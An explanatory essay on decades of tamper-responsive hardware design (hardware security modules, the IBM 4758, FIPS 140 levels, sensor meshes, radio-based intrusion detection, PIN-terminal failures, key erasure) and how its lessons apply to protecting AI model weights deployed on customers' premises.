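# What decades of tamper-responsive hardware design teach about protecting model weights from misuse

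## Secure hardware, model weights and who holds them

Tamper-responsive hardware detects a break-in as it happens and responds, usually by erasing the secrets inside before the intruder can read them. Banks, governments and armed forces have relied on it for decades to guard cryptographic keys, the short strings of digits that lock and unlock encrypted data. More recently, AI developers and security researchers have started asking whether the same engineering could protect a trained AI model kept in a building the developer does not control.

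### What a thief gets

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives good answers. Anyone who can read the weights can run the model and can also change it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organisation RAND, focuses on them because they are the product of almost everything expensive about developing a model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and the architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights.

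Stolen weights are easy to misuse. A developer that runs its own model can block requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but these safeguards work only on its own servers and don't apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere. Developers also train some refusals into the weights, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove them.

The developer also cannot get the copy back, because a copied file works as well as the original and nobody can find and delete every duplicate. RAND knew of one such permanent leak of a leading model, or two on a generous count: a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Weights differ in this way from the secrets that tamper-responsive hardware was developed to protect. A bank that learns of a stolen key can cancel it and issue another, which makes the old key nearly useless, but a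 stolen model keeps working even after its developer trains a new one.

From 1 January 2027, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

### How customers reach a model

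Most people use a strong model as a hosted service. They send questions over the internet to the developer's computers, which run the model and return answers, so the weights stay with the developer. A customer can still learn something about the model from its answers (model extraction), for instance by training another model on them (distillation). This produces an imitation of the model without copying its weights.

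Open weights are at the other extreme: the developer publishes them in readable form for anyone to download. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that users can run these models on their own computers without sharing data with the developer, which matters in healthcare and finance. Open release also makes misuse harder to monitor. NTIA's example is Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. According to the summary of Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), "Once model weights are published, developers lose control." RAND left public models out of its study because there is no value in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download.

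Customer-held encrypted weights fall between the two. The developer delivers the model encrypted, and it runs on hardware that the customer owns or controls. The customer keeps its data on its own premises, and the developer hopes to keep its weights secret. Closed models have already moved onto customers' premises. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In April 2025 Google announced that customers would be able to run its closed Gemini models in their own data centres on a product named Google Distributed Cloud, including at sites with no internet connection. Neither group of customers seems likely to steal the weights, but in both cases someone other than the developer controls physical access to the hardware that holds them.

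Encryption protects model weights only until a chip decrypts them to run the model, so the developer needs assurance about that chip before handing over the decryption key. The usual proposal is for the hardware to sign a statement of what it is and what software it is running (attestation), and for the developer to send the key only if the statement meets the developer's conditions (key release). This technology is young. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to approved machines. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips.

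### Modules, vaults and alarms

The older tradition centres on the cryptographic module, a device that stores secret keys and computes with them without revealing them. When a bank checks a customer's PIN, for example, its main computer sends the encrypted PIN to the module, which does the calculation internally and returns only the result. A hardware security module (HSM) is a cryptographic module for servers. A module's security boundary is the surface inside which secrets may exist in readable form.

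Smith (2010), in *Hardware Security Modules*, lists burglars with access to a laboratory among the reasons for buying a hardware security module (HSM), along with more mundane threats such as cleaning staff who steal small electronics and employees with careless computing habits. He also describes a use closer to the case of AI weights, in which an HSM can protect outsiders from the organisation that hosts it. For example, an HSM can house the server side of an online shop so that a dishonest merchant cannot get at customers' data.

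The standard vocabulary for how such devices resist a physical attack comes from Steve Weingart, an IBM engineer. Weingart, in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* (2000), separates three approaches:

- **Tamper-resistant** devices are hard to break into, like a bank vault. Thick steel slows the attacker down, though Weingart mentions thieves who simply towed cash machines away with chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. A careful thief can also repair the damage, and then the owner may never learn of the loss.
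- **Tamper-evident** devices show afterwards that someone broke in. Weingart's example is white paint that bleeds red when someone scratches it. This works only if somebody comes to look.
- **Tamper-responsive** devices work like a burglar alarm. They detect the intrusion and react, and a device that stands alone, with no guard to call, may react by destroying its own secrets. Because they do not depend on weight, they suit small and portable equipment.

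Designers combine the three. Smith adds that specialists in the field do not believe any hardware is "tamper-proof", even when it is marketed that way.

Tamper evidence alone can be enough to protect keys. If a courier delivers a container of new keys with a broken seal, the recipient throws the keys away unused and has lost very little. Evidence does almost nothing to keep weights secret, because by the time an inspector sees signs of tampering, someone has already taken a copy that will keep its value. It could still deter a customer who fears a lawsuit, but a developer that wants the weights to stay secret has to rely on tamper resistance and response.

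Size is a second difficulty. A key takes up a few hundred or a few thousand bits, while RAND puts frontier models in the terabytes. Smith observes that HSMs often have older and slower processors than desktop computers, partly because a sealed package traps heat. That hardly matters for checking PINs, but large models need fast, hot chips, so nobody will run one inside a classic HSM. The module can keep the decryption key, but the readable weights will be in the memory of an AI accelerator, so the security boundary has to include the accelerator as well.

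### From weighted codebooks to the IBM 4758

People were destroying secrets to keep them from enemies long before electronics. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook on security engineering, begins with naval codebooks that were weighted so that sailors could throw them overboard before capture. Russian agencies printed one-time pads, sheets of single-use key, on highly flammable cellulose nitrate. These methods needed a person with time to act, and enemies who attacked by surprise often captured the key material intact. Engineers therefore built some mechanical cipher machines so that opening the case erased the key settings. In the 1970s the engineer Mikhail Atalla proposed a sealed box to manage bank PINs, which led to the first hardware security modules (HSMs). Their makers ran the key memory's power supply through switches on the lid, so that opening it erased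 the keys. Attackers could still cut through the casing, so makers added photocells and tilt switches. But a maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000 the better products had the sensitive parts in a solid block of epoxy, and the best ones also had a sensing barrier around that core.

The best known of these was the IBM 4758, a card that plugs into a server and has its own processor, memory and encryption hardware inside a tamper-sensing enclosure. NIST's *Certificate #35* records its validation on 25 November 1998 at level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, the US government standard of the time. Anderson calls it the first commercial product to reach that level. The certificate covered only the card's start-up firmware. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the 4758 and never worked out how to defeat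 the hardware, but they did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. As a result, the card is unusually well documented by both its builders and its attackers. Weingart wrote in 2000 that the US government had worked on the problem for over 25 years and that the results remained classified, so the public record over-represents commercial devices and university attackers.

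### What the FIPS 140 levels demand

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued FIPS 140-1 in 1994, replaced it with FIPS 140-2 in 2001, and then with FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). Accredited laboratories test modules against the standard. Each version has four levels, which the 1994 working group intended for settings ranging from a guarded facility to an ordinary office to a completely unprotected location. The physical requirements now come from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), from the chip maker AMD, summarizes them, and a table by the testing company atsec (2019) matches that summary on covers and doors at level 3.

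| Level | Physical requirement under FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components with a standard protective coating |
| 2 | Adds tamper evidence, and a covering that hides the inner workings from view |
| 3 | Adds a strong or hard enclosure, resistance to probing through openings, and detection and response at removable covers and doors; also either built-in protection against abnormal operating conditions or rigorous testing under them |
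| 4 | Extends detection and response to the entire enclosure; makes the built-in protection compulsory and adds protection against deliberately induced faults |

A module at level 3 or above should respond to tampering with zeroization, the immediate erasure of every unprotected key and other sensitive value it holds. The requirements increase most between level 3 and the top level. A level 3 module needs sensors on its doors but none in its walls, and Anderson remarks that experts often found devices at that level easy to attack. Level 3 therefore offers little assurance for a device that a motivated opponent holds for years.

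NIST warns that conformance "is not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure", and says a security system should make any attack cost more than it pays. It also makes the module's operator responsible for ensuring that the protection satisfies the owner of the information. This arrangement is awkward when customers hold the weights, because the operator is the customer, the information belongs to the developer, and the customer may be the party the developer worries about. The cost test is also harder to meet, because weights that took tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train justify a much larger attack budget than most of the data that NIST's four levels were meant to cover.

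According to Ivezic's *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (2026), all FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to "Historical" status on 21 September 2026, the status the 4758's certificate has. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, agencies may still buy and use these modules for existing systems. Replacements are arriving slowly. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for US federal agencies, counted 285 modules under active FIPS 140-3 review and another 234 in laboratory testing. It tells providers whose new module is still in the queue to either adopt it early or stay with a historical one, and to record either choice as a risk.

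### How strong an attacker?

A claim that a device is secure means little unless it specifies which attackers the device should resist. In 1991, for the 4753, a predecessor of the 4758, IBM engineers sorted attackers into three classes. Clever outsiders are intelligent but have modest equipment and incomplete knowledge, and they tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Knowledgeable insiders have specialised training, good instruments and potential access to most of the system. Funded organisations can assemble teams of specialists with the most advanced tools, and may recruit insiders. IBM designed the early 4753 to resist knowledgeable insiders and the 4758 to resist funded organisations.

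Anderson considers the scheme a bit dated. Clever outsiders now rent the equipment that once distinguished funded organisations, and funded organisations include commercial competitors and university groups such as his own.

RAND's 2024 report has become the usual starting point for the same question about weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, catalogues 38 ways of stealing weights, and defines five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) by people, time and money. Each category has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5). The last column below is a rough translation into IBM's terms.

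| RAND category | Typical effort | Budget | Security level | Nearest IBM class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 | Clever outsiders |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 | Clever outsiders |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months; or an insider with less money and real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 | Knowledgeable insiders, smaller funded organisations |
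| OC4, leading state-backed groups | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 | Funded organisations |
| OC5, top-priority operations of the strongest states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 | Funded organisations |

IBM's top class of attacker includes both well-run criminal groups and national intelligence services, and the budgets RAND assigns to these differ by a factor of a thousand. So the 4758 can be accurately described as "secure against funded organisations", but readers learn little from that about whether such a device would withstand a state determined to get a frontier model. RAND is more cautious about its highest security level. It describes SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that can "likely" thwart the matching attacker, but an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the highest-priority operations.

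RAND's SL4 is easily confused with level 4 in FIPS 140, which describes a single device. SL4 covers everything around the weights, including staff, networks, buildings and suppliers, so installing a level 4 module does not bring an organisation to SL4. SL4 does include some hardware measures. It calls for confidential computing where it is available, meaning a part of the processor that isolates and encrypts running code and data even from the machine's owner (a trusted execution environment, or TEE). It also calls for hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store, which is sensible because terabytes take time to copy. RAND addressed these measures to AI developers. It lists on-premises deployment among the five environments where weights need protection, but in a customer's building the customer controls the network cable, the guards and the visitor log, so the developer cannot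 carry out a good part of SL4.

The scale rests on feasibility scores that are a rounded summary of expert opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weak attackers, but their answers varied widely on physical access to systems and converged less on the strongest attackers. Those two areas matter most for hardware in a customer's hands. RAND warns against estimating the cost of each attack as if the attacker started from nothing, because states reuse the capabilities they build. This matters especially for mass-produced hardware, where one successful attack may defeat every device of the same kind. Security engineers call this a class break. Anderson gives the example of remote car keys, where reverse engineering of the devices led to a notable rise in car theft.

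The only substantial update since then is a RAND report of July 2026 on a related problem. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine how to protect the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which exist in conversations and people's memories as well as in files. They reprint the 2024 attacker categories and level definitions unchanged, but rename the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish them from a new set of levels for insights. They also point out that access to weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, so a developer whose weights are stolen may also have part of its research exposed.

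## How a module detects that it is being opened

Every sensor that detects intrusion into a tamper-responsive module works in roughly the same way. It measures something that stays steady while the module is intact, such as the resistance of a wire, and a circuit treats a large enough change from the expected value as an attack. Since the 1970s engineers have changed what they measure several times, usually because someone had found a way in that the existing sensor did not detect.

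### Lid switches, photocells and the service engineer

The first hardware security modules had lid switches that cut power to the key memory when someone opened the lid. This suited a bank's routine as well as its security. When a maintenance crew opened the lid to replace the batteries, they destroyed the keys, and the bank's own key custodians reloaded them afterwards, so the bank could hope that only trusted staff ever controlled the keys. Lid switches are still common. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) quotes the documentation of a module behind Amazon's cloud key service. The module provided physical security at level 3 of FIPS 140-2 and had a hard metal case, a removable cover and a tamper switch.

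A lid switch does not detect cuts through the walls, so makers added photocells, which detect light coming in through any opening. Tilt switches detect movement of the box. Weingart notes that tilt switches based on mercury or a pendulum cost less than solid-state motion sensors but are less sensitive and fail more often. Motion sensors can also pick up drilling and hammering.

The designers of these modules assumed that an intruder would be a stranger. The maintenance engineer came regularly, with tools and permission to open the case, and could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Bank procedures should have prevented this, because the custodians had to erase the live keys before the engineer started work, and different departments held different parts of the master key. But *Tamper Resistance* describes managers who gave the engineer all the parts to save trouble.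 One dishonest engineer had them type the keys into a laptop that recorded every keystroke, which no sensor in the module could have detected.

The epoxy-filled products of about 2000 guarded against the maintenance engineer by keeping everything that needs servicing, such as the batteries, outside the block that held the sensors, key memory and alarm circuit. An engineer could then service the module without reaching the secrets, and any cutting would leave marks or alert the guard who escorted him. Anderson thinks this expects too much of a minimum-wage guard, who cannot tell which tools a specialist needs for a repair. Epoxy on its own also detects nothing. Scraping it away is supposed to damage the components underneath, but a patient attacker can avoid that.

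### Wire, ink and urethane

The next generation put a sensor inside the epoxy. For µABYSS, a system from the mid-1980s, IBM wound nichrome wire about 0.08 mm thick around the device, embedded it in epoxy and connected it to a sensing circuit. Milling, etching or laser cutting should break the wire, which would erase the keys.

Weingart recommends a high-resistance wire for such a winding, so that the circuit can register small changes as well as a complete break or a short. The winding pattern also affects sensitivity. If one continuous wire makes 100 turns around a box and an intruder's metal tool touches two neighbouring turns, the current skips one turn and the resistance falls by only 1 per cent. If the wire instead doubles back on itself at its midpoint, two strands that lie side by side can be far apart along the wire. The same contact can then remove anywhere from almost none to almost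 all of the resistance, depending on how far it is from the fold. Weingart also wants the insulation to resemble the epoxy in appearance, to hide the wire's path, and in chemistry, so that a solvent that dissolves the epoxy also strips the wire and causes a short.

Some designers embedded a wire in epoxy, assuming that nobody could remove the epoxy without breaking the wire. But an attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy away, expose the wire intact, and then bypass it. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, showed that the problem remained by using acid etching to reach a live, battery-powered chip in the Vasco Digipass 270, a commercial security device.

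Printing the conductors costs less than winding them, but an ordinary circuit board is a poor choice for this. Its regularly spaced copper lines are easy to find and attach a wire to, so an intruder can feed the detection circuit false information. Weingart preferred a flexible sheet with narrow lines of conductive paste, which makers can wrap around the module. IBM took this approach with the 4753, whose metal shield came with a membrane printed in conductive ink, surrounded by a tougher, chemically similar material.

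The 4758 went further. Its membrane was a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag patterns of conductors, also made of urethane but with an additive that carries current. IBM potted the sheet in a chemically similar substance, so someone cutting into the card would have trouble finding a conductor, let alone connecting to it. A solid aluminium shield against electromagnetic eavesdropping lay inside the membrane, because an attacker could have cut a slot in an outer shield to serve as an antenna.

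In 2021, Staat and colleagues knew of no published attack that had defeated this kind of membrane on a current module. They add that manufacturers tend to keep their designs secret and academics rarely work on the subject, so the lack of published attacks is weaker evidence of security than it sounds. The sealed package also traps heat, which limited how fast the components inside the IBM 4758 could run, according to *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001).

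A smartcard has no room for an envelope, so its makers put the mesh on the chip, as a layer of fine metal lines over the circuits. A cut or a short in these lines changes a signal that the chip checks. Götte and Scheuermann note in their slides for *Can't touch this* that an HSM has power at all times and destroys its contents when the power fails, while a smartcard has power only when it is in use. The smartcard's mesh therefore cannot detect tampering between uses.

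The mesh also covers only one side of the chip. In 2013 Helfmeier and colleagues bypassed integrated circuits' tamper detection by probing from the back, through the silicon. Weingart had warned of this weakness in 2000. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a laser can read and write memory cells from behind. He suggested building chips on a base other than silicon, such as sapphire, but warned that an attacker might grind the base thin enough to see through.

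### Attacks that cut nothing

A mesh does not detect an attacker who leaves the module closed and changes its temperature or supply voltage. Chips work correctly only within a certain range of each, and a module outside either range may leak secrets or fail to erase them. Weingart recommends a separate sensor for each condition.

| Sensor | Attack it answers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Cooling the memory, which can then hold its contents for seconds to hours without power | The module may meet similar cold during shipping |
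| Voltage | Supplying too much or too little power, so that the processor misreads instructions or the erasure circuit fails | The sensor needs a reference that does not vary with the supply it monitors |
| Radiation | Exposing the memory to X-rays, which can burn in the contents so that neither power loss nor overwriting removes them | Affordable sensors measure the intensity at one moment and not the total dose |

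An attacker can imprint memory whose contents never change by exposing it for long enough to radiation too weak to trip the sensor. A sensor that measures the total dose would detect this, but in 2000 Weingart knew of none that was small, cheap and easy to read. He also warned that cheap radiation sensors deteriorate with age and exposure.

A chip that tolerates high temperature and low voltage separately may still behave unpredictably under both. Manufacturers often leave such combinations out of their specifications because they never expected anyone to use the part that way. The designer of a secure module therefore has to work out the safe range for the whole circuit and treat anything outside it as an attack.

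The 4758 had all three sensors as well as its membrane. Similar combinations remained in use two decades later. *Physical Unclonable Functions* (2019), a talk at a camp of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, described the protections of selected HSMs, including carbon meshes, light detectors and temperature sensors.

### Envelopes that hold their own key

A module that erases its keys when opened must detect intrusion at all times, even in a crate or on a shelf, so it needs a battery. Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that the battery has become the approach's weak point. It adds weight, makes the module less robust, rules out long storage and complicates shipping. They also see a conflict between making sensitive measurements, which takes power, and running for years on a small battery. They acknowledge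 that battery-backed monitoring has one great strength, which is that it detects an intrusion and responds instantly, even when the system is off.

An alternative is a physically unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from the measured physical quirks of an object. In 2018, Immler and colleagues presented B-TREPID, an envelope of this kind containing a fine mesh of electrodes. Each crossing or neighbouring pair of electrodes has a small capacitance, which varies slightly between envelopes because manufacturing is never perfectly uniform. When the system starts, a circuit under the envelope first checks the mesh for breaks and shorts. It then measures the capacitances, turns them into a cryptographic key and uses it to decrypt the protected computer's firmware.

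When the power is off, the module holds no readable key, so it has nothing to erase. Drilling through the envelope changes the capacitances, so at the next start the circuit derives the wrong key and the firmware stays encrypted. The team showed that the scheme was feasible, and a later version used standard flexible circuit board, which many factories can make.

Damage is hard to tell from noise. Capacitance also varies a little with temperature and age, and the circuit must produce the same key every time, so the design has to correct small errors. If it corrects too much, it also corrects the effect of a small hole. The key protects the module only until it starts. A running module has decrypted its firmware and holds secrets in working memory, so it still needs a sensor that reacts immediately. Battery-free envelopes are therefore most attractive for transport and storage, and less useful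 for a machine that runs around the clock. The 2018 survey, which Immler and Obermaier describe as a position paper, recommends envelopes that Immler helped to invent, but its criticisms of batteries agree with what other builders of these modules report.

### Moving meshes

All these meshes have to be very fine, because an intruder who can hold a tool still has time to work around a coarse one. Götte and Scheuermann (2022), in *Can't Touch This*, propose an inertial HSM, which spins the mesh to deny the intruder that time. An intruder would have to work on a moving surface or stop it. According to their earlier technical report, *Inertial HSMs Thwart Advanced Physical Attacks* (2021), consumer-grade accelerometers and gyroscopes on the rotor easily detect an attempt to stop it.

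The mesh that Staat and colleagues describe rotates at more than 500 revolutions a minute. At that rate, a point on the mesh ten centimetres from the axis moves at about five metres a second and returns to the same position every 0.12 seconds. The mesh can therefore be coarser, and a coarse mesh can be made without a specialised factory. But the motor has to run for as long as the module holds secrets, so the design suits a module in a server room better than one in transit.

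### Radio waves inside the case

Staat and colleagues set out to protect a whole server rather than a single card. They put two antennas inside a metal case and sent radio signals from one to the other. The signals bounce off everything in the case, so opening the lid or inserting a needle changes the pattern that arrives. The method needs no brittle mesh, and an owner can add it to an existing machine and reset it after legitimate maintenance. Weingart had listed microwave motion sensors in 2000, but only to detect movement in a room or a box.

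The system measures the signal's strength at 500 frequencies between 2 and 9 GHz and compares each value with a reference that it recorded when the machine was known to be intact. If *a* is the strength now and *b* the reference strength, the difference at that frequency works out to

*d* = (*a* − *b*)² / (*a*² + *b*²)

This is 0 when the two are equal and approaches 1 when they are very different. A doubling or a halving gives 0.2. Some frequencies arrive thousands of times more strongly than others, so without dividing by the sum of the squares, the weak ones would have almost no effect on the average. The system averages *d* over all the frequencies and raises an alarm when the average passes a threshold.

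In a test, a robot pushed medical needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected needles only 0.1 mm thick once they were 16 mm deep. It was much less sensitive near the walls, and a 0.3 mm needle had little effect until it was about 10 mm inside.

The harder test was a working Dell server, whose fans and changing temperature also alter the radio pattern. For ten days the researchers varied the processor load and repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm. Before the test they recorded 300 readings from the untouched server and discarded the 30 per cent of frequencies that fluctuated most. With the threshold set so that no reading taken without the needle raised an alarm, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions using a costly laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 using a pair of radio chips that cost less than $5 each.

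The 117 tested positions exclude nearly a third of the 170 that the needle could physically reach in the server, mostly because the antennas covered those areas poorly. The paper says that protecting them would take more antennas. The underside of the main circuit board was probably exposed as well, because the board sits close to the bottom of the case and the system detects little near the walls. The laboratory instrument took a quarter of a second per reading, and the system averaged ten readings, so a response would come seconds after an intrusion, whereas a broken wire registers at once. Every test used a metal needle, and the paper lists detecting tools made of material that radio waves pass through as an open problem.

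*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) addresses some of the other weaknesses. One is that a system transmitting across 7 GHz of spectrum is likely to run into radio regulations. In tests at 250 positions in a desktop computer, measuring across the full band missed no needles, but measuring across only 20 MHz of it missed 77 per cent. The proposed remedy is a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. A controller can switch each reflector between two states to change how the waves travel.

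The panel helped most with fan noise. In the narrow band, with random panel settings and the fan off, the system missed about 24 per cent of needles. With the fan running, the same threshold produced false alarms on 83 per cent of readings with no needle present. A higher threshold stopped the false alarms but made the system miss 77 per cent of needles. When an algorithm chose the panel setting that best suppressed the fan's effect, the system missed 23 per cent with the fan running and gave no false alarms. This is a large improvement, but a bank would not accept a device that misses nearly one needle in four.

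Another weakness of the 2021 design was its assumption that no attacker could work out how an intrusion would change the radio pattern. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues instead assume that the attacker has a perfect copy of the machine and can mask the change by transmitting a signal. A secret, random panel setting makes the change hard to predict. In simulations based on their measurements, the masked intrusion escaped detection less than 10 per cent of the time at the best frequencies. The system's security then depends on keeping the panel setting secret, which is a more familiar problem than making a computer impossible to copy.

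### What the sensors in PIN terminals missed

The best-documented failure of tamper sensing involves the terminals on which shoppers enter their PINs. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) studied two models widely used in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought the terminals online for less than $20 each. Both models had passed Visa's approval scheme. A terminal could meet Visa's physical requirement in several ways, for example if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000, or if inserting a PIN-stealing device would take more than ten hours.

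*Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009) describes several tamper sensors in the Ingenico terminal. Opening the case released a switch, and four contacts pressed by the front panel detected its removal. One entire layer of the circuit board was a sensor mesh to detect drilling from behind. The mesh continued up a small wall that protected the switch, and another mesh surrounded the processor, set in potting material. The Dione terminal had a sealed case and a contact that detected opening, but nothing to detect drilling from the rear. Both terminals protected their own cryptographic keys fairly well.

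The card and the terminal exchanged the customer's account details and PIN over a connection outside the protected core. Most banks had chosen cheap cards that could not handle encrypted PINs, so this information travelled in readable form. Anyone who recorded it could make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw money wherever machines still accepted strips. The researchers reached this connection in both terminals without setting off any sensor, using a bent paper clip in one and a needle in the other. Attaching the probe took minutes with some practice. *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, a summary for the public, puts the cost of the recording equipment at a couple of hundred pounds. The researchers repeated the attack in a London shop for the BBC and captured a journalist's card details and PIN.

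The Ingenico's mesh was meant to detect drilling, but its designers had left holes in the board for optional parts, so nobody had to drill. As with the service engineer and the back of the smartcard chip, the sensors worked as intended, but the attacker used a route that the designers had not considered. Sensors protect only the routes that someone thought of, so laboratory certification helps only if the laboratory considered routes that the designers missed.

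The certificates in this case gave less assurance than they appeared to. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products, and the researchers believe this rewards lenient ones. The Ingenico terminal had also passed an evaluation under Common Criteria, an international scheme for assessing security products, but without the scheme's official oversight. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that runs the scheme in the UK, did not know about the device. APACS, the trade association of the UK banks, had approved it based on a secret report and would not name the laboratory. The researchers told the industry of their findings in November 2007. APACS replied that the attack was harder than they claimed and unprofitable for criminals, and it refused to withdraw the terminals. A court later convicted a defendant of a £2 million fraud that used tampered terminals.

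The researchers recommended changing the data rather than adding sensors. Banks could issue cards that accept encrypted PINs, and could store different security codes on the chip and the magnetic strip, so that a recording of the chip's data would not be enough to copy the card. Encrypting PINs would not fully solve the problem, because on eight of the fifteen cards they examined, an attacker could alter the list of supported verification methods and make the terminal send the PIN unencrypted. They also doubted that anyone could build a small, cheap terminal that met the written requirements, because the terminal must have an open slot for the customer's card.

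## How a module destroys its secrets

Once a sensor detects an intrusion, the module has to destroy its secrets before the intruder reaches them. The IBM 4758 does this with a circuit that works independently of the card's processor. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* rejects a software response as "unreliable and too slow". A program can erase a key only while the processor works and has power, and an intruder may damage the processor or cut the power in the first moments of an attack.

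### From sensor signal to erased key

The card has three main kinds of memory. Flash memory holds the programs and stored data, and keeps its contents without power. Dynamic RAM (DRAM), a computer's ordinary working memory, needs power and constant refreshing. The most important secrets are in a small amount of battery-backed static RAM, which needs so little power that the battery can maintain it while the server is off. The same battery runs the tamper circuit, so the card can respond even when it is unplugged.

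*Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes a circuit that responds to tampering by connecting the static RAM's power line to ground, which drains the memory quickly. Engineers call this crowbarring. At the same time, the circuit isolates the memory's data, address and control lines, because current arriving through them could preserve the memory's contents. It also holds the rest of the card in reset, so the processor cannot run.

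IBM later made the erasure faster. In the security policy for a successor, the 4765, IBM (2012) describes a special memory chip that clears the most valuable secrets within microseconds. The card's other memory chips lose their contents more slowly, but they hold only data encrypted under a key that by then no longer exists.

Some abnormal readings trigger a milder response than erasure. The supply voltage falls every time someone switches the server off, so a low voltage only makes the 4758 hold its processor in reset until the voltage recovers. A voltage above the safe limit triggers erasure. The card treats heat similarly, resetting above the operating limit and erasing its secrets above the storage limit.

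The 4758's original security policy (IBM, 1998) also covers attacks through software. If someone loads a lower-level program that the owner of a secret does not trust, the card should destroy that secret before the program can read it.

Recent work on programmable chips supports the decision to keep the response separate from the processor. *Chypnosis* (2025) reports that a lasting drop in supply voltage can disable a chip's built-in detection and response while its memory keeps its contents. The researchers notified the chip makers AMD and Microchip in June 2026, after a follow-up study, *Chypothermia* (2026). The 4758's tamper circuit is less exposed to this problem because it monitors the supply voltage and switches to its own battery when outside power fails.

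### A small key for a large file

A module can only erase flash memory in whole sectors, which takes much longer than clearing RAM. The 4758's designers believed that no tamper-responding device could be sure of having enough power to erase its flash, so they assumed that an intruder willing to destroy the card could read everything in flash.

They solved this by encrypting the data in flash and keeping the key in battery-backed RAM. When the tamper circuit clears the key, the encrypted data survives but nobody can read it. Smith and Weingart also mention moving encrypted data out of the module to the host computer's disk, which can be as large as the owner wants.

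Later designs follow the same principle. The 4765 keeps a 256-bit key in its fast-erasing chip and uses it to encrypt the private key that proves the card's identity. Cryptech, an open HSM design, has a small master-key memory of about 1,024 bits, a larger encrypted key store, and a tamper circuit designed to erase the master key.

A worked example shows how much this matters for an AI model. The assumptions are:

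- The model has one trillion parameters and stores each in one byte, so the file is 1 terabyte (10¹² bytes).
- The storage can overwrite data at a steady 5 gigabytes a second and draws 10 watts while doing so.
- One pass of overwriting is enough.
- A single 256-bit key encrypts the whole file.

Overwriting the file takes 10¹² ÷ (5 × 10⁹) = 200 seconds. An intruder who stops the process after ten seconds still has 95 per cent of the file. Overwriting also takes 200 seconds × 10 watts = 2,000 joules, which must come from a battery if the intruder has cut the mains. Ten drives working in parallel would finish in 20 seconds but draw ten times the power, so they would use the same energy.

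The 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, and the file is about 31 billion times larger. A circuit can clear the key in microseconds with hardly any energy, regardless of the model's size.

This part of the 4758's design therefore carries over directly to stored weights. Unlike overwriting, erasing the only key also makes earlier copies of the encrypted file useless, including backups. The developer still has to trust the encryption, and the key must not have leaked before the erasure.

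### Other copies of the key

Erasing a key protects the data only if no other copy of the key exists. The 4758 meets this condition for its own identity key, which it generates internally with a hardware random number generator and never exports. No copy remains after the tamper circuit erases the key.

Bank master keys also exist outside the module, because custodians need them to reload it after servicing. They are usually stored as components in separate safes. Cryptech's design likewise has a connection for devices that back up the master key. Without a backup, a bank whose module erased its master key on a false trigger would lose everything encrypted under that key. But a thief who opens the safes can get the key without touching the module.

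A key for model weights also starts outside the module, because the developer encrypts the model before delivering it. The developer therefore has at least one copy of the key, and a customer who runs the model on several machines may have a copy in each. Erasing the key in one machine leaves the other copies intact. Unlike the bank, though, the developer still has the original model and can send a new key after a false trigger, so the customer needs no backup key on site.

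### Weights in working memory

Erasing the key also does not protect weights that an accelerator has already decrypted to run the model. In the example, that means a terabyte in working memory, and someone who can read it does not need the key.

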